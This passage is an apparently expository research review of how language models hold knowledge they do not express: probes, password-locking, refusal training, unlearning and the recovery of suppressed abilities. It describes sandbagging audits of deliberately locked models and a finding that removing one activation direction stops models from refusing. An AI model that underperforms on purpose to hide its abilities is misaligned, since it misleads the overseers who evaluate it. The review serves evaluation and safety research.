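Changing the pretraining data did make the facts available. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from encyclopedias and books did not have this effect.

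Frontier models seem to have a milder form of the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the article text that precedes it. It counts the fact as known if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of which reverse the direction of the fact.

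GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. It recalled 63 per cent of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 85 per cent of those from the most-visited.

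When such models could "think" by writing intermediate text before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Perhaps the intermediate text supplies some of the missing context. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to answer at once, and might have done better if they could have written out the biography first.

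Calderon and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that hidden knowledge may likewise be knowledge a model can recall only in the right context. If so, a better prompt could bring out some of the answers that Gekhman and colleagues found only with a probe.

### A skill that develops before prompts can bring it out

Skills can also go unexpressed. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image. Its prompts were lists of numbers specifying a circle's colour and size. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could combine what it had learned to draw a small blue one.

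With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on saved versions of the model. They exaggerated the prompt by asking for a much purer blue than any in training. Separately, they changed the model's activations directly, strengthening the part that corresponded to "blue" and weakening the part for "large". Both methods produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps.

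The interventions themselves are unlikely to have supplied the skill, even though the researchers tried several strengths of each and used the best. The same interventions did not work earlier in training, so the model had to learn something before they could work.

They also took the part of the finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. In some runs, this brought out the skill at about the same point as the other methods, which suggests that the rest of the network could already draw the circle but the prompt was not yet reaching it properly. In other runs it did not work, so this explanation may not always hold.

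A larger experiment used photographs of celebrities, with no women in hats among the training pictures. After two million training steps, ordinary prompts still could not get the model to produce women in hats, but changing its activations could. However, most of the evidence comes from very simple pictures, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts are often related in more complicated ways.

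### What blocks the knowledge and what releases it

The obstacle is different in each case:

| | Facts about real people and products | Invented biographies | Small blue circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is | In activations that combine the question with a possible answer | In the weights, tied to the text before the fact | In the part of the network that draws, at least in some runs |
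| What blocks it | The right answer is too improbable for the model to produce, for unknown reasons | A question gives the name without the preceding text | Ordinary prompts do not activate the concepts properly |
| What releases it | Adding the right answer to a list and letting a probe choose | The original text, or more varied pretraining | Exaggerated prompts, changed activations or, in some runs, more training |

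A weak supervisor's chance of success would differ between these cases. For the facts in *Inside-Out*, somebody has to propose the right answer, and neither the model nor a supervisor who doesn't know it is likely to. This is less of a problem in Burns and colleagues' language tasks, because a yes-or-no question already contains the answer the model has to judge. Good results on such tasks may therefore overstate how well weak supervision would work on open questions.

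Burns and colleagues found that weak labels can make a concept more salient, but with the invented biographies, even correct labels did not create the missing link between name and employer. A perfect supervisor would therefore fail with that model if it could only fine-tune it on questions and answers. The image model needed no new information about how to draw a small blue circle, but someone had to know which concepts to strengthen. That is much easier for colours and sizes than for knowledge that people lack.

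### Does a probe show what the model knows?

Much of this evidence depends on probes, and a probe can find an answer that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the activations may encode the property, but later layers may not use it.

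A probe can also learn the task from its own training labels. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted user requests into eight classes by the kind of outside help they needed, such as a search or a booking. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the correct class 94 per cent of the time, while the model managed 68 per cent when asked. But the researchers had devised the classes, and the probes learned them from 1,600 labeled requests, while the prompt contained only four examples. Simple classifiers that used only the words of the requests reached 83 to 86 per cent after the same training, so some of the gap probably comes from the extra labels.

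*Inside-Out* is less open to this objection. A probe trained on labels about other people's marriages cannot learn from them whom a particular person married, so if the probe ranks the right spouse first, the information should come from the model. The probe could still be using some other clue, however.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives reasons to take this worry seriously. The researchers asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe had a 96 per cent chance of scoring a valid conclusion above an invalid one, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 89 per cent. The model was strongly biased towards "yes", and moving the cut-off for that difference raised its accuracy from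 50 to 81 per cent. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's outputs.

A constant bias of this kind cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues also used the model's output when it checked an answer. They compared answers to the same question, so a bias that raises every score equally does not change the ranking.

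Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When models generated their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. The *Inside-Out* probe may have used similar clues. Its correct training examples exactly matched the wording in a database, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The right answers that the researchers later added by hand also came from the database, so a probe that had partly learned to recognise the database's style would rank them too high. In the Volvo example, the probe scored the database's answer, "Volvo Buses", at 0.465 and the equally correct "Volvo" at only 0.080. One example proves little, but comparing the probe with a text-only classifier would help settle whether it relied on such clues.

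Another control is to use a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Across all questions, other models' activations generally worked about as well as the model's own, largely because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a model's own activations gave predictions about 5 per cent better, but they gave no advantage in mathematics. The factual result is evidence that activations carry some information about facts that is specific to the model, though predicting success is easier than identifying the right answer.

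A better control would be a model that was never taught the knowledge being tested, like the chess models that researchers have trained without the targets for a particular skill. For Gemma, this would mean repeating its pretraining without the relevant facts.

These controls don't show that the model uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer factual questions falsely. They split its activations into thousands of simpler features and removed some of those that a truth probe relied on. Removing random features changed 1 per cent of the answers, removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing features that also strongly affected the model's output changed up to 27 per cent. Most changes were from "true" to "false", regardless of which was correct, so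 even features that influence the answer need not make it more accurate.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that some activations changed the model's answer even though probes could read little from them. Probes could read the count clearly from other activations, but those had no effect on the answer.

For latent knowledge, however, it would be too strict to require that the model already use the information when it answers, because then the knowledge would not be latent. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one probe found the right answer in a model's activations, while another found the wrong answer that the model went on to choose. A supervisor needs to know whether the model can be made to use the right one. Park and colleagues showed that their image model could be made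 to use what it knew, by changing its activations and getting the missing picture. Allen-Zhu and Li could show without probes that their models held the facts, because the models could complete the biographies. In *Inside-Out*, the probe chose among answers, but the model still did not produce the right one.

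## What do locking, refusal training and unlearning change inside a model?

When a model fails to show something it learned, and nobody deliberately suppressed it, researchers have to work out the cause afterwards. Artificial suppression is easier to study because researchers know the training data and the loss. These largely determine what the model has to learn, but they don't show how the network does it.

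### Password-locking

To hide an ability behind a password, Greenblatt and colleagues need good and bad answers to the same kinds of question. The good ones come from a strong model, which they usually fine-tune first to make it better at the task. (For multiple-choice questions, they use the correct answers instead.) The bad ones come from a much smaller model, such as Pythia-1B, which they train to imitate the strong model so that it at least attempts the task. The training set is the union of two sets of pairs:

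D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a question, and the loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning.

Because the questions in both halves come from the same distribution, the model can predict which kind of answer comes next only from the password, not from a question's subject, difficulty or wording. The easiest way to fit the data is therefore to answer well when the password is present and imitate the weak model otherwise.

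Some of the variations that Greenblatt and colleagues tried fit this account. The model also gave poor answers on subjects outside the locking data, as one would expect if it had learned to answer badly by default. Locking worked less well when each subject had its own password, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart.

Training on the weak half of the data lowers the probability of the right answer only as far as needed to imitate the weak model. If the weak model gets questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" right 20 per cent of the time, a locked model that imitates it perfectly will give the right answer a probability of about 0.2 when the password is absent. Training on the strong half preserves the ability, because the model can't fit the strong answers without it.

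Most of these models learned the lock after a long pretraining. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on locked data, and these took two to four times as many examples to unlock. A lock may therefore be harder to undo if the model learns it along with the skill.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, developers collect requests that they want the model to decline, and pair each one with a refusal. The simplest loss is again the supervised one:

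loss = −log P(refusal | request)

Another option is preference optimisation, which also uses the answer that the developers want the model to avoid. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the loss for a popular version, direct preference optimisation. Applied to refusals, it is:

loss = −(1/β) × log σ(β × log[P(refusal)/P₀(refusal)] − β × log[P(answer)/P₀(answer)])

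P₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the model tends to move from its starting point. The loss falls if the refusal becomes more probable or the answer becomes less probable. Supervised training lowers the answer's probability only indirectly, by raising the refusal's.

Neither loss requires the model to forget anything. A model that has learned to refuse questions about Australia can still write a news story about the Australian federal parliament and set it in Canberra, because the training covered only questions. Refusal can also depend on the form of the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less when they must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

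Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the knowledge stays. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation. In all of them, refusal largely depended on one direction in the space of activations. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga. If such a small part of the activations controls whether a model answers, refusal training can't have erased what the model needs to answer.

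Later work complicates this picture. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when it complies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and requests the model could not fulfil. Each set had its own direction, but they all shared a common core.

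These findings suggest that refusal is more complex than a single switch, but not that the knowledge is gone. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) is consistent with this. In models trained on artificial text, safety training mostly changed the weights so that they produced output in directions the earlier weights had not used. The change was largest for unsafe inputs. Such an addition can alter how a model responds to some requests while leaving the older computations almost untouched.

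A refusal is also easier to recognise than the other kinds of suppression, because a model that declines to answer has plainly not tried.

### Unlearning

Unlearning has the more ambitious goal of making a trained model behave as if it had never been taught the unwanted material. Retraining without that data would achieve this, but it usually costs too much. Researchers instead train the existing model further on a "forget set" of the unwanted material. They usually add a second loss term to preserve the model's performance on other data, the "retain set".

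The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the usual training loss:

loss = log P(answer | question), averaged over the forget set

Training lowers this loss by making the answer less probable. The loss has no lower bound because a log-probability can always fall further. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the model just as strongly after it has stopped giving the answer, which damages its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and that it began to produce gibberish.

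Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the part of the preference loss that concerns the unwanted answer:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β), averaged over the forget set

P is the answer's current probability and P₀ its probability before unlearning. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push from each example by a weight:

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

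At the start P equals P₀, so the weight is 1. If β is 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less probable, the weight is only about 0.02. NPO therefore makes smaller updates for answers that the model has already stopped giving. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

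The unlearning methods were tested on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget a tenth of these authors, negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain term was the only method whose results did not differ significantly from those of a model never taught about them. The NPO-trained model still answered in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong facts.

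Gradient ascent and NPO always push the answer's probability down, however gently, and neither loss includes a target for where it should end up. A model that was never taught the answer would still give it some probability, so both methods can over-suppress the answer, making it less probable than it would be in that model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations instead of the answers. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as:

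loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

h stands for the activations at one layer, and h₀ for those of the original model on the same text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets the target distance along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for all text on the forgotten subject towards the same meaningless point. If it worked perfectly, the later layers would receive the same activations for a question about Australia's capital as for one about its longest river. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

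The right answer doesn't appear in this loss. It becomes less probable because the later layers receive no useful input. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this makes the model less confident about its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced RMU, used a more meaningful target. It took the difference between the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice at some subject and one that called it an expert, and pushed the activations for the forget set in that direction. This version updated only three layers. The weights of the other layers, and whatever they stored about the subject, were therefore unchanged, but the layers after the edit received distorted input.

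### How much of the ability stays

Researchers can tell from the loss what training targets, but they have to examine the network to find out whether the old ability survives. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose skills they could define exactly.

In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string. Nearly all of its counting examples asked for the number of a's, and hardly any asked for the number of b's. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model did well on such strings and badly on others, so it had apparently not learned to count b's. It seems to have kept counting a's and added one:

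new output = g(f(x)), where f counts the a's and g adds 1

They call g a wrapper, a small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability without changing the ability itself. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. These results were clearest when fine-tuning used a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each step. With a higher rate, the probe sometimes did worse.

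Jain and colleagues also tried to train plot twists out of small language models that write children's stories. After one of their procedures, an automatic classifier detected twists in 12 per cent of the stories, the same share as for a model never taught to write them. But probes showed that fine-tuning at a low learning rate had removed little of the information about twists, and the models relearned twists faster than the never-taught model learned them. Two models can therefore write twists equally rarely even though only one lacks the ability.

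The wrapper is a plausible explanation for password-locking, though the cases differ slightly because Jain and colleagues gave their model a new task, while Greenblatt and colleagues kept the task and trained the model to do it badly.

For unlearning, there is more direct evidence. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron contributes to a forgotten answer:

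influence = the neuron's activation × the change in P(answer) per unit of activation

A neuron's influence is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. Yang and colleagues used gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods to unlearn facts about celebrities from models with 3 billion parameters. In most cases, the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank. The models had mostly learned to oppose the answer, while many of the neurons that supported it still did.

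This influence score is only an approximation, but Yang and colleagues also tested whether the opposing neurons matter. They added a penalty that stops negative influences from growing during unlearning, so the method has to reduce the positive ones. They then retrained the Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. It got 15 per cent of them right after unlearning with the penalty, and 18 to 68 per cent after the other methods. Blocking this way of hiding the facts seems to have made the removal more thorough, although some facts still came back.

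Other studies locate the change elsewhere. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, swapped activations and weights between versions of a model from before and after unlearning. They attribute most of the effect to a change in how the final layers retrieve knowledge, and conclude that the stored knowledge remains. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and found that unlearning reduces a model's attention to the important words in a prompt. Emphasising those words brought back much of the knowledge without changing the weights. The model still possesses facts recovered this way under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because the emphasis doesn't supply the answer.

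These accounts may all be partly right, because the methods act on different parts of the network. The accounts differ on where the blocker is, but in all of them much of the knowledge survives. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) give another reason to think it does. They made a model forget the names of some invented authors, then fine-tuned it on similar questions about other authors, and the forgotten names came back. The new data didn't contain those names, so they must have come from the model.

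Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey work up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and truly forgetting, which would mean matching a model retrained without the data. They find that none of the families of methods they review achieves true forgetting.

### A feature that fades without disappearing

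The middle possibility, a weakened representation, is hard to observe in a language model because nobody knows exactly how the model represents a given fact. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) studies it in a network small enough to trace completely. The network is trained to compress 16 numbers, each the strength of one feature, into four and then reconstruct the original 16. Four numbers can't hold 16 features separately, so the features have to share space. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, lie in opposite directions along the same line.

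Samanta and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct everything. They then added a penalty on the output for B:

loss = average reconstruction error + (output for B)²

At first they kept the compression step fixed, so that only the step that produces the outputs could change. The output for B fell almost to zero. Before the penalty, this output had an 85 per cent chance of being higher for an input that contained B than for one that did not. Afterwards the chance was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Restoring only the bias that sets this output's threshold raised the chance to 82 per cent. The network was still computing a useful score for B, but the score was below the threshold at which the output responds.

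An output can rise without the feature recovering. In another test, the researchers ignored the sign of the hidden score and used only its size. The output for B rose, but it rose more when only A was present, so the output was worse than guessing at detecting B. Testing only inputs that contained B would have led to the false conclusion that the feature was back.

When the compression step could also learn, B's contribution to the four compressed numbers fell from 0.2 to about 0.002. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe on the compressed numbers did little better than guessing.

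To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues went back to the networks with a suppressed output and trained them further in three ways:

| What the further training covered | Size of B's contribution afterwards (0.2 before) |
|---|---|
| The 15 other outputs, with B present in some inputs | 0.0025 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B absent from every input | 0.2 |
| Only the output for B, with the penalty | 0.18 |

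Training the other outputs thus weakened B far more than training against B did. B carries no information about the other features in this experiment, so its presence in the shared space only disturbs their reconstruction. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra error is:

extra error = (σ²/n) × vᵀHv

Here v is the direction and size of B's contribution, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of features, and H describes how strongly v affects the other outputs. Halving the contribution cuts the extra error to a quarter, so ordinary training on the other outputs keeps shrinking the contribution.

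Some information about B remained even though a linear probe could no longer detect it. A more flexible probe, made of decision trees, had a 72 per cent chance of scoring an input with B above one without it, compared with 93 per cent before suppression. Adding a little random noise reduced this to chance level.

This is a very small network, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models follows the same course. Even at this size, adding a layer or changing the output function gave different results, and restoring the bias required a copy from before the suppression. The most important limitation is that the network's features are independent. In a language model, knowledge of one subject often helps predict text about another, so training on other text might preserve a fact instead of weakening it.

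If the mechanism carries over, it would matter for natural latency as well as unlearning. The retain term in unlearning trains a model on everything except the target, which could weaken the target as a side effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated tasks could do the same, and the model might then hold faint knowledge that it no longer expresses, even though nobody trained it to hide anything.

### How the methods compare with natural latency

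Password-locking and refusal training leave an ability largely intact but keep the model from using it. A method can therefore bring the ability back by removing or bypassing the obstacle. Naturally latent knowledge may have no such obstacle, and a method may instead have to create a missing link, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

In another respect, password-locking resembles natural latency quite closely. It trains a model to imitate a weak model's answers, which makes the right answers less probable, and ordinary pretraining can do the same. If the pretraining text often calls Sydney the capital of Australia, learning to predict that text makes "Canberra" less probable. Gradient ascent and NPO have no such natural counterpart, because they penalise the right answer itself.

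| | Did the model once express the skill? | Is there a learned blocker? | Does training push the right answer down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locking | Yes, and it still does with the password | Yes, a rule that depends on the password | Yes, to about the weak model's level when the password is absent |
| Refusal training | Usually, and often still does in other contexts | Yes, one or more directions in the activations | Below the refusal, though perhaps not below wrong answers |
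| Unlearning | Yes, before unlearning | Usually, though the knowledge itself may also be weaker | Directly with gradient ascent and NPO, possibly too far; indirectly with RMU |
| Naturally latent knowledge | Not necessarily | None that anyone trained on purpose; a link may be missing instead | Not deliberately, though common mistakes in the training text can outrank it |

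## How well do strong and weak supervision bring back a suppressed capability?

A locked ability is still in the weights, so further training can often bring it back, though how much returns depends on the training data. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models without the password, using correct demonstrations, rewards for correct answers, or a weaker model's answers. They then compared each model's score with its score when the password is in the prompt. This password score is a cleaner ceiling than the one in most weak-to-strong experiments because measuring it doesn't require further training, which might teach the model something new.

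### What a few good demonstrations recover

The experiments date from May 2024 and cover five tasks. One is a toy task for very small models. The other four use pretrained models with about 7 billion parameters:

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
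| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. In mathematics, the locked model solved about 3 per cent of problems without the password and roughly 45 per cent after training on 512 demonstrations. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

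The model trained on that single demonstration for 256 to 1,024 passes. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best test score. Making that choice requires correct answers, as did Burns and colleagues' ideal stopping point, but there were only three options, so it probably added little to the scores.

Explaining mistakes was the exception. Training on the reference explanations left the model well below the score it reached with the password, while training on explanations from its unlocked counterpart brought it very close to that score. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the counterpart had learned the task partly through preference optimisation, which works better here than fine-tuning on the references. Correct demonstrations therefore sometimes bring out only part of an ability, probably because the model cannot imitate them well.

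Prompting was much less effective than training. Greenblatt and colleagues put correctly answered examples in the prompt, guessed at passwords and tried some simple jailbreaks, but only text very close to the real password raised the scores. Prompts with correct examples failed even on the mathematics model, which, unlike the multiple-choice model, had not been trained to resist them. By contrast, for the largest models Burns and colleagues tested, five examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning. A suppressed ability can therefore be harder to bring out by prompting than a natural one, even when training brings it out very easily.

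How well prompting works also depends on the task and on how the capability was locked. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the activations behind a capability unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's activations directly, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Prompting may work better on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one letter.

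Single demonstrations also work on larger models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested two locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, called Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises. One correct demonstration from the relevant test fully restored the hidden performance of both.

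Training always raised Cedar above its password score, and Oak gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises, although the password added only 13. Two models that had never been locked also gained 10 points each on one of the tests. Some of these gains may come from the method, since Taylor and colleagues trained for many passes and kept the version with the highest score. But one example probably couldn't teach a model enough science or logic to gain ten points, so the models that had never been locked may already have had some ability that their original scores didn't reflect.

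A large gain from a single demonstration is not always elicitation, because the demonstration can supply the answer. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always made the same moves, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen in the demonstration. Most models rose to nearly 100 per cent, whether or not they had been locked.

### How far the recovery spreads

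Demonstrations on one subject can restore performance on others. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked mathematics model only on algebra, and it recovered as much on geometry and number problems as it did after training on all three. Training on one level of difficulty also restored performance at the other levels. A model locked on both code and mathematics recovered on both after training on either. On the multiple-choice questions, recovery varied more by subject.

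Much of this held even when each subject had its own password. The hardest exception to interpret is mathematics with a separate password for each difficulty level. That lock worked so poorly that the model already solved about 31 per cent of problems without a password, which left less to recover.

In another version, the model solved mathematics problems well in English but learned to imitate the weak model when the problem was in Spanish and used a different notation. Training on a few good solutions in the Spanish format was enough to unlock the model, although it had seen none while it was being locked. This training probably stopped the model from treating the format as a signal to answer badly, rather than teaching it mathematics in Spanish from scratch.

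Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "correct in general" remains more salient to the model than "correct in biology". We would also expect this result if the model had learned a single habit of answering like the weak model, and training on any subject weakened that habit in all subjects.

Recovery spreads less to other tasks when the habit is narrow. Taylor and colleagues found that training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 points at noughts and crosses. Training Oak on one example from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but had no effect on the hacking exercises, the only tasks on which its ability was suppressed. Someone who trained Oak only on the reasoning test would have found no sign of the missing ability.

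Burns and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on models that had not been locked, fine-tuning them on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles and testing them on hard ones. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hard ones they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The locked mathematics models, by contrast, generalized from easy problems to hard ones with almost no loss in performance.

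The chess models may have lacked the skill for the hardest puzzles, or may already have been using all the skill they had, so their results do not prove that natural knowledge transfers less. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on harder ones. But in a locked model, the same obstacle blocks both easy and hard problems, while a model with naturally latent knowledge may have no such obstacle.

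### Rewards without demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write a good answer, but a person or a program can recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could then recover a locked ability. One of the methods that worked was expert iteration:

1. The locked model answers 640 problems, without the password.
2. The researchers keep 64 of the answers, taking correct ones first and filling any remaining places at random.
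3. They fine-tune the model on those 64 answers.
4. They repeat this with the new model, for 50 rounds in all.

Suppose the locked model solves 1 per cent of the problems. About 6 of its 640 answers will be correct, and these will make up about 10 per cent of the 64 it trains on. The next round then starts from a better model. But if the locked model solves only one problem in 100,000, all 50 rounds together would produce less than one correct answer on average, and the model would be training on randomly chosen wrong answers.

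Expert iteration and a repeated form of preference optimisation recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes, if the locked model imitated a good enough weak model. With worse weak models, learning slowed and sometimes stopped. Pythia-1B was so poor at mathematics that a model imitating it rarely produced solutions that could be rewarded. Training with rewards also failed for models locked to produce random tokens.

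A few mediocre demonstrations can help reinforcement learning bring back a suppressed capability. Greenblatt and colleagues took models that had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, fine-tuned them on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, and then applied reinforcement learning. This often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations only had to get the model to produce some correct answers that could earn a reward, not show its full ability.

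The first stage worked best when it ended before the model's accuracy peaked. Longer training may have made the model imitate Pythia-7B more closely, leaving it less likely to produce the better answers that rewards depend on.

Models that were never locked can also fail to produce good answers to reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They kept only problems that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. On the graph puzzles, the smaller models never succeeded, so the researchers had to leave those models out.

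Even with such problems removed, the results differed widely. On mathematics and science, Qwen models learned nearly as well from 8 problems as from 2,048, while Llama models needed at least 512 to improve much on new problems. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain the difference. Llama also reached the maximum reward sooner, apparently by memorising the training problems. Its written reasoning often did not support its final answers, so the rewards could reinforce correct answers without reinforcing a way of reaching them.

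Rahman and colleagues also corrupted the rewards. When half of the labels were wrong, Llama did worse on new mathematics problems, although its training reward rose much as before. They corrected this weakness by first fine-tuning a Llama base model on worked reasoning. The model then generalised from few problems, partly wrong rewards and rewards based on its own outputs. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Further pretraining on mathematics made the reasoning examples more effective, but could not replace them.

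A locked model would be a poor test for this kind of failure. It has already learned a good way to solve the problems, so once it produces correct answers, rewarding them will usually strengthen that method. In a natural case, the model may have to build a reliable method from knowledge it already has. The Llama results don't show whether the worked examples elicited such a method or taught it.

### Demonstrations from a weaker model

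The test closest to weak-to-strong training uses demonstrations from Llama 7B, which is better than the weak model that the locked model imitates but worse than the locked model with its password. After training on these demonstrations, the locked model scored higher than Llama 7B but lower than it did with the password, often much lower. More demonstrations did not close the gap.

This limits what a developer can conclude from such training. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2024 safety evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 had been hiding a greater ability, the evaluation might have underestimated that ability.

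This is broadly the effect Burns and colleagues found, and Greenblatt and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that copying all of the weaker model's errors is too hard for the student. But there are several differences.

The most obvious difference is the starting point. Burns and colleagues' students were base models that nobody had trained to do badly, and in chess they could already play better than their weakest supervisors. A locked model starts well below Llama 7B because it has learned to imitate Pythia, which is worse. Its improvement therefore includes the easy step from Pythia's level up to Llama's, as well as any gain beyond that.

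Training can also disturb the lock by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on more answers from the same weak model they had already learned to imitate. This should have changed very little, but it slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. In preliminary results on the toy task, the effect appeared only in models that had learned the lock after the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that the effect is too small to explain their main results. Still, it shows that a locked model can improve without better information about the task, which would be much harder to explain in a model that nobody had locked.

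When their supervisors were much weaker, Burns and colleagues' students often peaked early in training and then got worse. Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a similar peak in locked models and found only a small one, in mathematics, when the models were trained on Llama 7B's demonstrations.

The researchers also tried locked models that had a second password. One password made the model answer as well as it could, and the other made it imitate the model that would later supply the demonstrations. When they trained it on those demonstrations without either password, it reached the demonstrator's level faster and matched the demonstrator more closely, and the small peak shrank further. This fits Burns and colleagues' worry about imitation saliency. A student that has already learned to imitate its supervisor can fit weak demonstrations by imitating it again.

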